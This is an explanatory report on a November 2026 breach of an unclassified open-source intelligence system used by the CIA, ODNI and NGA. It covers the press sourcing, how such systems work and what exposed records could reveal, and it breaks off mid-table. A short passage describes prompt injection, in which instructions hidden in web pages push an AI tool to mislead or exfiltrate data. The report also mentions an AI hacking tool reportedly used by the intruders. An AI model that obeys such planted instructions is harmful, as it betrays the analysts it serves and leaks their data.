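# The November 2026 breach of an unclassified open-source intelligence system used by the CIA, ODNI and NGA

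## What happened, and how did it become public?

On 24 November 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers had broken into a computer network that US spy agencies use to search public and commercial material for intelligence. The breach exposed some unclassified information from at least three agencies: the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). People familiar with the matter told reporters that the hackers had not reached classified material and that the problem was already over. They did not say what the hackers saw or took.

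The network supports open-source intelligence (OSINT), which draws on material that anyone can find or buy. Cooper's *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, gave the internet, commercial satellites and private data brokers as examples of sources. The press coverage does not name the system or the agency that runs it. The method of entry is also unknown. On 25 November, ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA's Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026), an item in a security news digest, noted that nobody had published it, any software flaw the intruders had used, or the technical traces that would let other organisations check their own networks.

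Almost everything known about the breach comes from people who spoke to reporters on condition of anonymity, so who said what, and when, matters more than it would for an event with a public record.

### Three agencies and a shared network

The CIA is the main foreign intelligence service of the United States. It gathers secrets abroad, largely from human sources, and writes analysis for the president and other senior officials. Congress created the ODNI in 2004, after the intelligence failures that preceded the attacks of 11 September 2001, to coordinate the country's intelligence agencies. Its head, the director of national intelligence, is the president's chief adviser on intelligence. Jay Clayton held the post when the breach became public. The NGA, part of the Department of Defense, works on maps and studies satellite and aerial images to establish what is where on the earth's surface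 and how it is changing.

None of the reports explains why these agencies would share an analysis network, but the agencies' work suggests some reasons. Public and commercial material is useful to all of them, and it carries few of the restrictions that make classified reports hard to share. A CIA analyst following the construction of a foreign port and an NGA analyst measuring it in overhead images may well want the same shipping records, local news and commercial satellite pictures. A shared system would keep the government from collecting, and perhaps paying for, the same data several times. It would also let one break-in expose several agencies at once, as this one did.

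### What "unclassified" means

US officials classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security. The three levels, in order of increasing expected damage, are confidential, secret and top secret. People need a security clearance and a work-related reason to read classified material. Agencies keep the material on separate computer networks, cut off from the public internet, so that outsiders cannot simply connect remotely.

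Everything else is unclassified, a broad category that includes press releases, but also personnel records, contract files and internal correspondence that an agency would never give to outsiders. The label reflects a formal decision about secrecy, and much unclassified information is still sensitive. Unclassified networks are usually connected to the internet because their users need email and the web, and this gives hackers a way to try to break in.

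Hackers have breached unclassified government systems before. In November 2014, hackers reportedly breached the State Department's unclassified email system. *U.S. officials say Russians hacked White House computer system* (Hackett, 2015) reported the following April that investigators were linking the same hackers to an intrusion at the White House, citing a CNN report that also relied on unnamed officials.

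The breach of the unclassified system is easy to confuse with a separate outage on a classified network in November 2026. The internal classified network of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was down for days in the week before the CIA story broke. Officials said that no cyberattack had caused the outage.

### From the first report to the suspicion of China

The New York Times reported the breach first. Its report was online by 3:33 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday 24 November, the time shown on an early version of Cooper's AP story, which credits the newspaper. The Florida radio station WDBO had posted AP's story four minutes earlier. The early AP version misdated the New York Times report to "Friday", which would place the disclosure on 20 November, but the 4:29 p.m. version corrected the day. On the night of 20 November, CNN had reported a different breach,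 of an FBI criminal-information database.

The first New York Times version named two agencies, the CIA and the ODNI. It said they had "recently discovered" a breach of an open-source analysis system and that classified material was not in jeopardy, according to a summary by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026). *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* (Backus and Miller, 2026), which *Newsweek* published at 4:18 p.m., already relayed from the New York Times that the breach was thought to have exposed information at other government agencies as well.

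Two specialist outlets followed within about an hour and a half. The security news site CyberScoop published Starks (2026), *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, at 5:01 p.m. Nextgov, which covers federal government technology, published DiMolfetta (2026), *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, at 5:46 p.m. Both outlets confirmed the breach with their own sources. CNN was also pursuing the story that day. The CIA declined to comment to the network, according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026).

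By the evening, the New York Times had updated its report to include the NGA. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reprints the updated report in full. The Singapore newspaper posted it at 5:59 p.m. Eastern time and last revised it at 7:24 p.m. It opens with "the CIA and at least two other spy agencies" and, citing two people, names the other two as the NGA and the ODNI. This wording leaves open whether more agencies were affected. The story also refers to "intrusions", in the plural, and to a hacker who had gained access to "at least one government system", which leaves open whether other systems were breached.

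The updated version also reported that some of the newspaper's sources believed the hackers had used Artex, an AI-powered hacking tool. Two of them said that early signs pointed to China, although investigators did not yet know who was responsible.

Ten days later, on 4 December, the New York Times reported the second claim with more confidence, saying that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible" for several recent intrusions into government systems. Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026) quoted the report that evening. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) said officials were "quite confident" about the open-source system in particular.

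Other outlets then repeated the story. Reuters distributed a summary, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* (2026), and said it could not independently verify the report. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) listed the Department of Agriculture as a victim alongside the CIA and the FBI. On 6 December, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) added the view of a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute.

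### The missing date

None of these reports dates the break-in or its discovery more precisely than "recently". The agencies must have found the breach before the afternoon of 24 November, and probably not just before, because AP's source already described the matter as resolved. The Straits Times reported that Artex became publicly available in July 2026. If the hackers used it and had no access to it before its release, they broke in between July and late November. Otherwise, the reports don't establish an earliest date for the break-in. Intruders can stay in a network unnoticed for a long time, so a recent discovery does not imply a recent break-in.

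The New York Times named three agencies in its report of 24 November. ThreatRoundup, a security news digest, cited another security news site, The Record, and wrote that at least two other spy agencies were "reportedly hit the same day" as the CIA and the ODNI. This could give the false impression that hackers struck four or more agencies on 24 November, which is the date of the Times report.

### Who was speaking

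In the coverage described here, no official of the CIA, the ODNI or the NGA spoke about the breach on the record. The New York Times said its sources wanted anonymity because they were discussing a sensitive security matter that was not yet public. AP's source was not authorised to speak by name. The only named person Starks quoted, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, was an outsider commenting on press reports.

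The agencies' press offices released little information, and their responses were inconsistent. The CIA declined to comment to the New York Times, CyberScoop and CNN, but an unnamed CIA official gave the *Washington Examiner* a short statement, which Inquisitr reproduced. An unnamed ODNI official gave a one-sentence reassurance that appeared in several places. The table shows which outlets had their own source on the breach and which relied on others' reporting.

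| Outlet | Own source on the breach | Response from officials |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 24 November (reprint in The Straits Times) | Several: US officials and other people familiar with the matter, all unnamed | CIA declined to comment; NGA did not respond; an unnamed ODNI official gave a brief statement |
| AP (Cooper) | One unnamed person | None reported |
| CyberScoop (Starks) | One unnamed person | CIA declined to comment; ODNI did not immediately respond |
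| Nextgov (DiMolfetta) | Two unnamed people | None reported in the story's summary |
| *Washington Examiner* (as relayed by Inquisitr) | An unnamed CIA official | The official's own statement |
| *Newsweek* (Backus and Miller) | None; repeats AP and the New York Times | FBI referred questions to the CIA, which did not immediately respond |
| Xinhua | None; repeats the New York Times | None reported |
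| Reuters, 4 December (in The Jerusalem Post) | None; repeats the New York Times | White House, FBI and Chinese Embassy did not immediately respond |

The breach very likely took place. Five newsrooms reported it from their own sources, and the agencies did not deny it when they had the chance. In a statement to the *Examiner*, the CIA official took for granted that something had gone wrong on an unclassified network.

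The five sources may not be five different people, though, since one person could have spoken to several reporters. The CIA official, CyberScoop's source and one of Nextgov's sources all described a "disruption" and said it had not affected classified systems, as they might if they were repeating a prepared line. CyberScoop's source also referred to "our classified networks", which suggests that the source works in government and has an interest in reassuring the public. The reassuring claims may therefore come from fewer people than the number of articles suggests.

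On 24 November, only some of the New York Times' sources made the claims about Artex and China, although ThreatRoundup, citing The Record, said Nextgov had also reported the use of Artex. Neither the CIA nor the ODNI had confirmed it by 25 November.

### Two misleading summaries

Two of the articles have a summary line that overstates the reporting below it. Errors like these spread because many people read only the headline or the preview in a search result.

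The description attached to CyberScoop's web page, which search engines and social media display, begins with the claim that the CIA and the ODNI "confirmed a data breach", but neither agency had confirmed anything to CyberScoop. In the article, Starks wrote that CyberScoop had confirmed the breach through its unnamed source, that the CIA had declined to comment and that the ODNI had not immediately responded.

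The other error is more serious because it changes what the hackers are supposed to have reached. The Jerusalem Post ran the Reuters story of 4 December under a headline about "classified CIA, FBI systems". Reuters, like the New York Times, wrote of "sensitive networks", and an unclassified network can be sensitive. The text uses the word "classified" only once, to mean "rated", in a passage about how well AI companies protect their models. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) carried the same Reuters story without the word in its headline, and Inquisitr's account of the New York Times report describes the CIA's system as unclassified.

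## What does an open-source intelligence analysis system do?

The breached system "looks for intelligence insights in public, unclassified material", according to a New York Times report reprinted by The Straits Times. The New York Times, AP and CyberScoop reported little else about it. They did not name it or say who built it, how large it is, or whether it runs on government servers or in a company's cloud. Its general workings are easier to guess at, because systems of this kind do similar jobs and US agencies have publicly described several of their own. No report links any of those systems to the breach.

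ODNI's *The INT of First Resort*, a joint strategy for 2024–2026, defines OSINT as intelligence drawn from public or purchased material that addresses "specific intelligence priorities, requirements, or gaps". A newspaper article about a harbour, for example, becomes intelligence only when an analyst uses it to answer a question that the government has. An analysis system helps analysts do that work.

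### From a web page to a finished report

To illustrate the steps, suppose an analyst wants to know whether a foreign government is preparing a commercial port to receive warships. This example is invented, and the breached system may work differently.

The system first collects material. A program called a crawler fetches web pages, follows their links and saves a copy of each page with its address and the time. It returns later to look for changes, and the system keeps its copy even if the owner deletes the page. For the port, the crawler might save local newspapers, the port authority's notices and a dredging company's job advertisements. The system usually gets social media posts from a company that resells them or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. Satellite companies sell pictures from their archives and take new ones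 to order, so the analyst can compare the quay in March and October.

Other data comes from brokers. Companies sell data generated by phones, cars and household appliances, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024). The Intercept (2025), a news site that obtained ODNI contract documents, listed phone locations, property records, biometric data and social media content among the data agencies buy. The port analyst would probably care more about ships' positions and customs records.

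ODNI's *Solutions Solicitation* (2025), a notice inviting companies to bid for work, lists three ways an agency can access data it buys. The agency can query the seller's database through an API, log in to the seller's platform, or take a bulk copy. The choice affects what an intruder could find. A bulk copy puts the whole data set on the agency's network. A query leaves most of the data with the seller, but it also shows the seller what the agency is looking for, and both sides may keep a record of it.

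The material arrives in many languages and formats, so software next transcribes speech, extracts text from images, translates and removes duplicates. Ewbank (2024), who was the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation until early 2024, wrote in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the agency uses AI for sorting, translation and transcription.

Software then tags each item with the people, companies, places and dates it mentions. Good tags let the analyst find the port under all three spellings of its name. The system uses the words and tags to build an index, which, like the index of a book, lists where each term appears. A search can then use the index instead of reading millions of documents. Tags also make sharing practical. If the CIA and the NGA label the same harbour differently, neither will find the other's material, so ODNI planned common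 tagging standards.

The analyst can now search for the port's name combined with "dredging", narrow the results to the past year and read what comes up. If a search proves useful, she saves it, and the system runs it against each new item and alerts her when something matches. One morning, an alert points her to a call for bids to build a deeper berth.

She could also put her question to a chatbot. Such tools commonly search for the stored passages closest in meaning to the question, then use a large language model to write an answer from those passages, with a link to each. Randy Nixon, then head of the CIA's open-source unit, described such links while the unit was still planning its own AI tool. He said analysts would see the original source and get answers that were "also sourced", according to ExecutiveGov, a government contracting news site that cited Bloomberg.

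The links matter because language models make things up. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, thought they were best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", according to an AP report in Fortune (2024). In the port case, the chatbot answers that the new berth is deeper than any container ship needs, and cites a trade magazine article. The analyst opens the article and finds that it is about a different port.

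She keeps the good material in a folder, adds notes and writes a draft. Colleagues comment on it, and an editor approves the final version. One such report, from June 2014, describes how the Syrian government exploited a humanitarian crisis to win truces and gain ground. It is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Open Source Center*, an online collection of finished government reports. A report can stand alone, or another analyst can combine it with secret sources on a classified network.

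### What the steps leave behind

Each step creates records. The table lists the main types of record such a system could hold, with examples from the invented port case.

| Record | What it contains | In the port example |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Saved pages, posts, pictures and bought data, with translations and tags | The call for bids, a year of ship positions, two satellite pictures of the quay |
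| Search history | Each search, with the user and the time | Forty searches for the port's name with words such as "dredging" |
| Saved topics | Searches that the system repeats, and the alerts they produce | A standing alert for the port, the dredging company and the navy |
| AI conversations | Questions to the chatbot, its answers and the passages it used | The question about the depth of the berth, and the wrong answer |
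| Notes and drafts | Excerpts, comments and unfinished judgements | A paragraph that rates naval use as "likely", and a colleague's objection |
| Finished reports | Approved text and a list of recipients | A two-page report on the port |
| User accounts | Names, email addresses, login data and permissions | The analyst's account, and the access key for the ship-tracking service |

Outsiders could find or buy much of the source data. The other records concern the agencies' own work and may exist nowhere else. Bernstein, the security specialist Starks quoted, thought an adversary would gain most from seeing what the CIA and the ODNI do with the public material. No official has said which of these records the breached system held.

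An agency could limit the damage from a theft by keeping fewer records, but some records protect the public from misuse of the data. Search logs let supervisors check whether an analyst has looked up a neighbour or a former spouse. ODNI's 2024 policy on bought data also requires agencies to document their use of the most sensitive kinds, although The Intercept pointed out that the duty applies only "to the extent practicable" and does not apply in emergencies.

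Another option is to make the records less informative. The plans for a shared ODNI data portal leave the analyst's agency out of usernames, which would make it harder for a thief or a data seller to work out which agency had asked about the port. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center found it ironic that officials would protect their own staff this way while buying up other people's data.

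### How US agencies organise the work

The CIA's open-source unit grew out of the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which gathered and translated world news for half a century, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)* (2015). In November 2005 the first director of national intelligence, John Negroponte, and the CIA's director, Porter Goss, announced a new Open Source Center built on that service. The centre was based at the CIA, and Goss ran it on Negroponte's behalf, according to ODNI's *Establishment of the DNI Open Source Center* (2005). In October 2015 it became the Open Source Enterprise, part of a new CIA directorate for digital work.

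Over the same period, the unit's output became harder for outsiders to see. From 1974 the public could read a daily selection of the translated news, until the Open Source Center cut off the feed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports*. In 2019 the Open Source Enterprise also shut its website. The Federation reported that many users were frustrated and that Congress later demanded a plan to make the unit's work easier to use.

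All 18 US intelligence organisations take part in open-source work, and three of them share its management. According to the ODNI's strategy, the CIA's director is responsible for the field as a whole and delegates daily management to the head of the Open Source Enterprise. The Defense Intelligence Agency coordinates the military side, and an "OSINT executive" at the ODNI works on policy and budgets with both agencies. The Open Source Enterprise does most of the open-source work and has moved between the CIA and the ODNI repeatedly, according to *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS. Because responsibilities are shared in this way, the list of agencies affected by the breach does not show who owns the system.

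#### The shared strategy

The ODNI and the CIA released the strategy in March 2024. They wanted every agency to be able to find data the others had already collected or bought, so they proposed a central catalogue of this data, common platforms for accessing it, and a system to show what each agency was collecting. They also wanted agencies to stop using their most sensitive methods to obtain information that was already public.

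ODNI's *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026* runs to the end of 2026. ODNI has moved its page about the strategy to an archived website that it no longer updates, and there is no public sign of a successor. It is unclear how many of the common platforms the agencies built.

#### The CIA's AI tool

Osiris, the best-known tool in this field, works on unclassified material. The Open Source Enterprise developed it and shared it with other agencies. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using it to get annotated summaries and ask follow-up questions through a chatbot, according to the AP report in Fortune. In an interview that month, also in Fortune (2024), Mulchandani called it "an absolute home run" and said it was the only large language model in wide use at the CIA that the agency had disclosed.

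Ewbank said that Osiris "does not produce analytic products". It helps specialists work through large amounts of material, test their assumptions and explore other scenarios, but they still write the report. Both she and Mulchandani had reason to present the tool favourably, and their accounts date from 2024, so the CIA may have changed or replaced it since. Osiris and the breached system are both unclassified systems for open-source intelligence, but other systems fit that description too, so it does not show that they are the same.

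#### A common shop for commercial data

The ODNI's other large project concerns how agencies buy data. Agencies have often bought the same data separately, sometimes without realising it, and paid for licences that hardly anyone used. In August 2024, the ODNI asked companies about a "data co-op" that could lower the cost (ODNI, 2024). In April 2025 it invited bids for a fuller version, the Intelligence Community Data Consortium.

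A manager from outside the government would collect the agencies' requests, negotiate with sellers and look for the best price. Analysts would reach the data through one website. ODNI asked for a "zero copy" design, in which the data stays on the sellers' computers as far as possible. It also asked for access on unclassified systems, with less copying to classified ones. The documents The Intercept obtained also mention analysis with large language models and "sentiment analysis", which tries to infer people's opinions from what they write or do.

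An ODNI spokesperson told the site that the office wanted to cut duplicate contracts and uphold Americans' civil liberties. Emile Ayoub, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, objected that the portal would give agencies cheap access to sensitive data about Americans without the court orders they would otherwise need. He also disliked a provision letting sellers help decide whether their own data counted as sensitive. Both sides may be right, because a central office can apply privacy rules more evenly than 18 separate buyers can, but it makes each purchase easier.

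It is unclear whether the consortium ever opened. ODNI has published no sign of a contract award or a launch in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the office's staff fell from about 2,000 in January 2025 to about 1,300 by mid-June 2026. ODNI's *Policies* still listed the policy on bought data in March 2026, but the office said there that it was reviewing the intelligence agencies' policies.

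Some members of Congress want more sharing too. According to a U.S. Congress report, the House version of the intelligence bill for fiscal 2026 had a section on avoiding duplicate data purchases by military intelligence agencies. Former officials and companies that sell open-source services lobbied for the bill's wider OSINT measures, according to Defense One (2025). In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee passed a bill for fiscal 2027 that would reveal more about how agencies fund this work. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) called it another attempt at OSINT reform, which suggests earlier attempts left much undone.

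### Why the network needs the internet

An OSINT system has to connect to the web to collect live pages. It also needs links to data sellers, and people in several agencies have to be able to log in. Bernstein told Starks that this openness makes such networks hard to protect, and that they could not work without it.

An attacker could try to get in through any of the system's connections. If the login page is reachable from outside, a stolen password may be enough. A flaw in any program that faces the internet may let an attacker in without a password, and an attacker who hacks a data seller could get in through a connection that the agency trusts.

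The collected material is itself a security risk because strangers wrote it. A crawler may save a document built to exploit a flaw in the software that opens it. AI tools are also exposed to a newer attack called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, hoping the model will follow them. This may produce a misleading summary, and if the model can also open files or send messages, the attacker may be able to use it to steal data.

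Collecting discreetly takes still more equipment. Websites can log each visitor's network address, so a crawler using a CIA address would show the port authority that the CIA was interested in its berths. An agency can route its traffic through intermediary computers to hide its origin, but then it has to secure those computers too.

The agencies could do more of the work on closed networks. A machine on the internet would collect the material and pass it through a one-way link to a network that outsiders cannot reach, where analysts would search it and write. This would protect the search history and drafts much better, but the agencies would have to store the data twice and wait for transfers, and every user of a classified network would need a clearance. One aim of the ODNI's plan for the consortium, however, is to copy less commercial data to classified systems.

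ODNI also wanted agencies to try out new tools on unclassified systems, which it said "present fewer risks and barriers than classified networks". A failed experiment there cannot expose classified files, but this approach puts the newest and least proven software on the networks that outsiders can most easily reach.

A compromise is to divide the unclassified system in two. One part would run the crawlers and AI tools that handle untrusted files. The other would hold analysts' notes, search logs and account data, and would accept only material that has been checked. An intruder who took over a crawler would find mostly copies of public web pages. It is not publicly known whether the breached system was divided this way.

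## What information was exposed, and can unclassified data do harm?

Nobody has said publicly which unclassified information the breach exposed, how much there was, or whether the hackers copied any of it. The New York Times' sources said it was not clear what the hackers had compromised, according to The Straits Times, and Cooper wrote much the same for AP.

Only CyberScoop's unnamed source described the scale of the exposure, telling Starks that it was limited. That could mean the hackers reached few files, were inside only briefly, or found files that were not very sensitive. A brief intrusion can still be serious. If 1,000 analysts each ran 50 searches a day for 250 working days, and each log entry took up 200 bytes, a year's search history would total 2.5 gigabytes. An ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second could send that out in under four minutes.

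"Exposed" means that the hackers could read the data, not necessarily that they stole it. To find out whether they did, investigators check which files the hackers opened and how much data left the network. If the system kept poor logs, or the hackers deleted them, the agencies may never know.

Later reports add nothing about the data. The New York Times returned to the story on 4 December, and Infobae's *Con la ayuda de la inteligencia artificial, China habría hackeado varias agencias* (2026) is a Spanish translation of that report. It was still unclear how extensive the breaches were and whether the hackers had gone beyond the opportunistic probing seen in similar earlier cases. The translation also calls the networks "confidenciales", which a reader could mistake for the lowest US level of classification. Two days later, Constantin still said the significance of the breaches was unclear.

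### What searches give away

Bernstein, the Huntress specialist, made the best-known argument for concern. He told Starks that anyone who can see what analysts search for and which topics they follow gets "a solid look at U.S. intelligence priorities and blind spots". His company sells protection against hackers, and his argument assumes that the hackers reached records of the analysts' work, which nobody has confirmed.

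An invented example shows how the inference would work. Suppose hackers copy a search history and find that a small group of analysts looked for five things in the second half of May:

- the name of a fertiliser factory, together with "ammonium perchlorate", an ingredient of solid rocket fuel
- conference papers by the factory's chief chemist
- freight timetables between the factory's town and a military test range
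- satellite pictures of the factory's loading yard, from 12 May onwards
- a trading company in a neighbouring country, together with "export licence"

Every answer is public or for sale, and any one of these searches could be routine. Together, the searches suggest that US analysts suspect the factory of making missile fuel, have linked it to the test range and have a possible supplier in mind. The government that owns the factory could load the trains under a roof, switch to another trader, or plant a newspaper article about fertiliser exports for the analysts to find.

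The date could do more damage than the rest. If nothing public happened on 12 May, the factory's owners will ask how the Americans knew where to start looking. An informant may have told them about a delivery, and a security service could begin its search for that person by listing everyone who knew of it. Analysts are supposed to keep secret leads off unclassified networks, but a date in a search can reveal such a lead while looking harmless to the analyst who types it.

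Blind spots are harder to infer from a search log than priorities, so this part of Bernstein's argument is weaker. If the log contains no searches for a second factory 40 kilometres away, the analysts may have missed it, or they may be studying it on a classified network or with a different tool. A thief who assumed they didn't know about the factory could make a serious mistake.

Search histories can also identify the person searching. In August 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers for researchers to study, replacing each customer's name with a number. Within days, New York Times reporters had worked out that user 4417749 was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town and for several people with her surname. Her case suggests that the ODNI's plan to leave an analyst's agency out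 of usernames would offer limited protection if someone stole a long search history. For example, a user who spends months measuring harbours in satellite pictures probably works for the NGA.

Other unclassified systems have also held information about what agencies are doing or want to do. In July 2025 the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites, confirmed an incident involving an unclassified website that companies use to offer products to intelligence agencies. People familiar with the hacking told The Washington Times (2025) that it had compromised data from Digital Hammer, a programme that gathers new technology for human intelligence, surveillance and counterintelligence. Companies' proposals can show what an agency hopes to do in a few years, much as searches show what it is working on now. The FBI has also told Congress about suspicious activity on an unclassified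 system that held sensitive surveillance information (Associated Press, *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activity on system holding sensitive surveillance information*).

### How harmless data sets combine

The other concern is the source data itself. The New York Times reported that information from data vendors can be "highly revealing, especially when combined with other tranches of data". US secrecy rules have long covered such combinations. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classified information let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they revealed a damaging connection that the separate items did not.

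A panel of advisers to the director of national intelligence examined this problem in a January 2022 report on commercially available information. The ODNI released a declassified version in June 2023. The panel found that such information was valuable to intelligence agencies and, for the same reasons, dangerous to the people it described. For example, phone location records could identify everyone who had attended a protest. In the wrong hands, the panel wrote, such data could facilitate "blackmail, stalking, harassment, and public shaming". Sellers often remove names, but the panel warned that a buyer can often identify the people by combining the data with other commercial data.

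The panel was mainly worried about what US agencies might do with the data, but it also noted that foreign adversaries benefit from the same commercial data market. It recommended that the agencies catalogue the commercial data they acquire. An agency would also need this catalogue after a breach, because it cannot assess a theft without knowing what data it held.

#### Four points on a map

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) measured how much removing names from data protects people. The study used fifteen months of mobile phone records for 1.5 million people in a small European country. Each time someone made or received a call or text, the phone company recorded the hour and the antenna that handled it. The researchers had these times and places for each person, but no names.

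They picked a few points at random from one person's trail and counted how many of the 1.5 million trails contained all of them. If only one did, those points singled that person out. Two points were enough for more than half of the people they tested, and four were enough for 95%.

A few points are enough to single out one person because each point rules out most of the remaining candidates. Suppose one person in 100 shares any given point, and the points are independent. One point then leaves 15,000 candidates out of 1.5 million, two leave 150, and three leave one or two. With a fourth, the expected number of people who match by chance falls to 0.015. Real movements are not independent, since colleagues share an office and families share a home, but few people share both with the same person.

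Making the data less precise did little to protect people's privacy. When the researchers merged neighbouring antennas and lengthened the time intervals, the share of unique trails fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution. Making the data ten times coarser therefore reduces that share to about 79% of its former value.

A thief who has singled out a trail still needs outside knowledge, such as a few dated photographs or a conference programme, to put a name to it. The study did not involve naming anyone. Someone who can match four points from such sources to a trail can then follow the rest of that person's movements over the fifteen months.

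The same method works on intelligence staff. A phone that is at CIA headquarters on weekdays and at a house in Virginia at night probably belongs to someone who works for the agency, and property records may show who owns the house. The Intercept listed both phone locations and property records among the data that US agencies buy. There are no reports that the breached system held either.

### The 2015 theft of personnel records

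The clearest example of serious harm from unclassified data involved the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civil service. In 2015 the agency disclosed that hackers had stolen two large sets of records. One contained personnel data on 4.2 million current and former federal employees. The other came from background investigations and covered 21.5 million people, of whom 19.7 million had applied for an investigation and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

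People who need a security clearance fill in a long form about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and past addresses. A foreign intelligence service could search these forms for people to blackmail or recruit. It could also use the answers to check whether a supposed diplomat's life story was true.

The CIA ran its own background investigations and kept the files elsewhere, but the theft still put its officers at risk. In September 2015 the Washington Post reported that the agency had pulled a number of officers out of the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution. Officials suspected China of the theft and feared it could compare the stolen State Department files with a list of embassy staff. Both were unclassified, but together they could expose CIA officers, because a diplomat without a file might work for the agency.

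The OPM breach shows that unclassified data can do harm, but its files were much more personal than anything reported to be in the system breached in 2026. They held detailed information on millions of people, including many who had never worked for the government. A system for analysing public material would have accounts for perhaps thousands of users, but no obvious reason to store their medical histories or fingerprints. Investigators also established that hackers copied the OPM data, whereas no one has said that data was copied in the 2026 breach.

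Even a short staff record can do harm if it links a name to the subject that person works on. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* that a breach that came to light in September 2026 exposed FBI analysts who work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. ShinyHunters, a criminal hacking group, claimed responsibility. A list of the open-source intelligence system's users and the topics each one followed would reveal similar information about the CIA.

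The OPM case is also a reason to be careful with early estimates. The office announced in June 2015 that the breach affected about 4 million people, then gave a figure of 21.5 million a month later. In September it raised its count of stolen fingerprint sets from 1.1 million to 5.6 million. CyberScoop's source called the 2026 exposure limited on the day the breach became public. Investigators may have had weeks to study it by then, but the OPM's first figures also followed weeks of investigation.

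### Reasons for calm

A foreign government can read the news and look at commercial satellite pictures without hacking the CIA. Cooper described the information in open-source systems as generally "public or semi-public", and even the more personal data is cheap. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), Sherman and colleagues at Duke University bought records on US service members for as little as 12 cents each. The records included names, home addresses, and health and financial details, and the brokers did little to check who was buying.

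The market became less open in 2024, when Congress barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to companies under their control. A spy agency could still buy through a front company, but a stolen copy would spare it the trouble and the risk of being caught. The agency would also get a collection that US analysts had already translated, tagged and matched, which would save work but probably reveal few new facts about the world.

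Foreign governments already know the outline of US priorities from the ODNI's annual threat assessment, which names the countries and dangers it considers most serious. China would learn little from a stolen search history that only confirmed that the CIA studies the Chinese navy. To be useful, the history would have to contain details, such as searches for a particular shipyard or engineer, and those details lose value as projects end and analysts move on to other questions.

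The method of attack may also have limited the theft. Constantin reported that Joe Lin, who runs the US offensive cyber company Twenty, said hackers who use AI tools to move very fast are "trading off on stealth" and on depth. If the intruders used such a tool here, they may have left or been noticed before they understood what they had found. This is speculative, and they could have copied a database without understanding it and studied it later.

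There is no public evidence that the hackers took search histories, notes or account data, but the agencies would have good reason to keep quiet about such a loss. Announcing that search logs had been taken would tell the thieves, and every other intelligence service, that the logs were worth reading.

There is little reason to worry about most of the source data, but much more reason to worry about the agencies' own records. The public evidence does not show which of the two the hackers reached, so it does not justify calling the breach either harmless or a disaster.

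### Which records would do the most harm?

The ranking below is inferred from how such systems usually work and is not a finding about this breach. It assumes the hackers copied a substantial amount of each type of record. Bernstein would probably put searches and saved topics first, but this ranking places user accounts above them because stolen account data can endanger individuals and help hackers get into other systems.

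| Rank | Record | Why it ranks here | What could change the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User accounts | Names can identify intelligence staff for years, and working passwords or access keys can open other systems | Less harm if usernames hide identities and the agencies replaced the passwords and keys quickly |
| 2 | Notes and drafts | Analysts write down what they believe, what they doubt and why | Less harm if they do most of their writing on classified networks |
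| 3 | AI conversations | A question in a full sentence often includes the reason for asking it | Less harm if the system deletes conversations after a short time |
| 4 | Saved topics | They list an analyst's lasting interests, with few idle searches mixed in | Less harm if the topics are as broad as "Chinese navy" |
| 5 | Search history | It shows interests and their timing, but buries them among routine searches | More harm if a date or a name points to a secret source |
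| 6 | Finished reports | They contain conclusions, but the authors expected many people to read them | More harm if the lists of recipients show who works on a subject |
| 7 | Source data | Other governments can find or buy most of it | Much more harm if it includes phone locations or other personal data |

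## How was the breach contained, and were classified systems untouched?

On 24 November, several officials and other unnamed people told reporters that the breach was over and that the hackers had not reached classified systems. They are probably right about the classified systems, because US agencies build those networks so that a hacker on the internet has no direct route into them. It is harder to check that the breach is over, because there is no public account of how the agencies stopped the hackers, removed them or repaired the system.

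### What officials said

CNN and Fox News also had their own sources. CNN had four, according to Webindia123's *US intelligence agencies CIA, ODNI hit by apparent cyberattack* (2026), a summary of CNN's report by the Indian news agency ANI. Inquisitr relayed what Fox had learned. The table lists every known statement on containment or classified systems, and the refusals to comment.

| Speaker | Outlet and date | Short quotation | What the speaker asserted | What remains open |
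|---|---|---|---|---|
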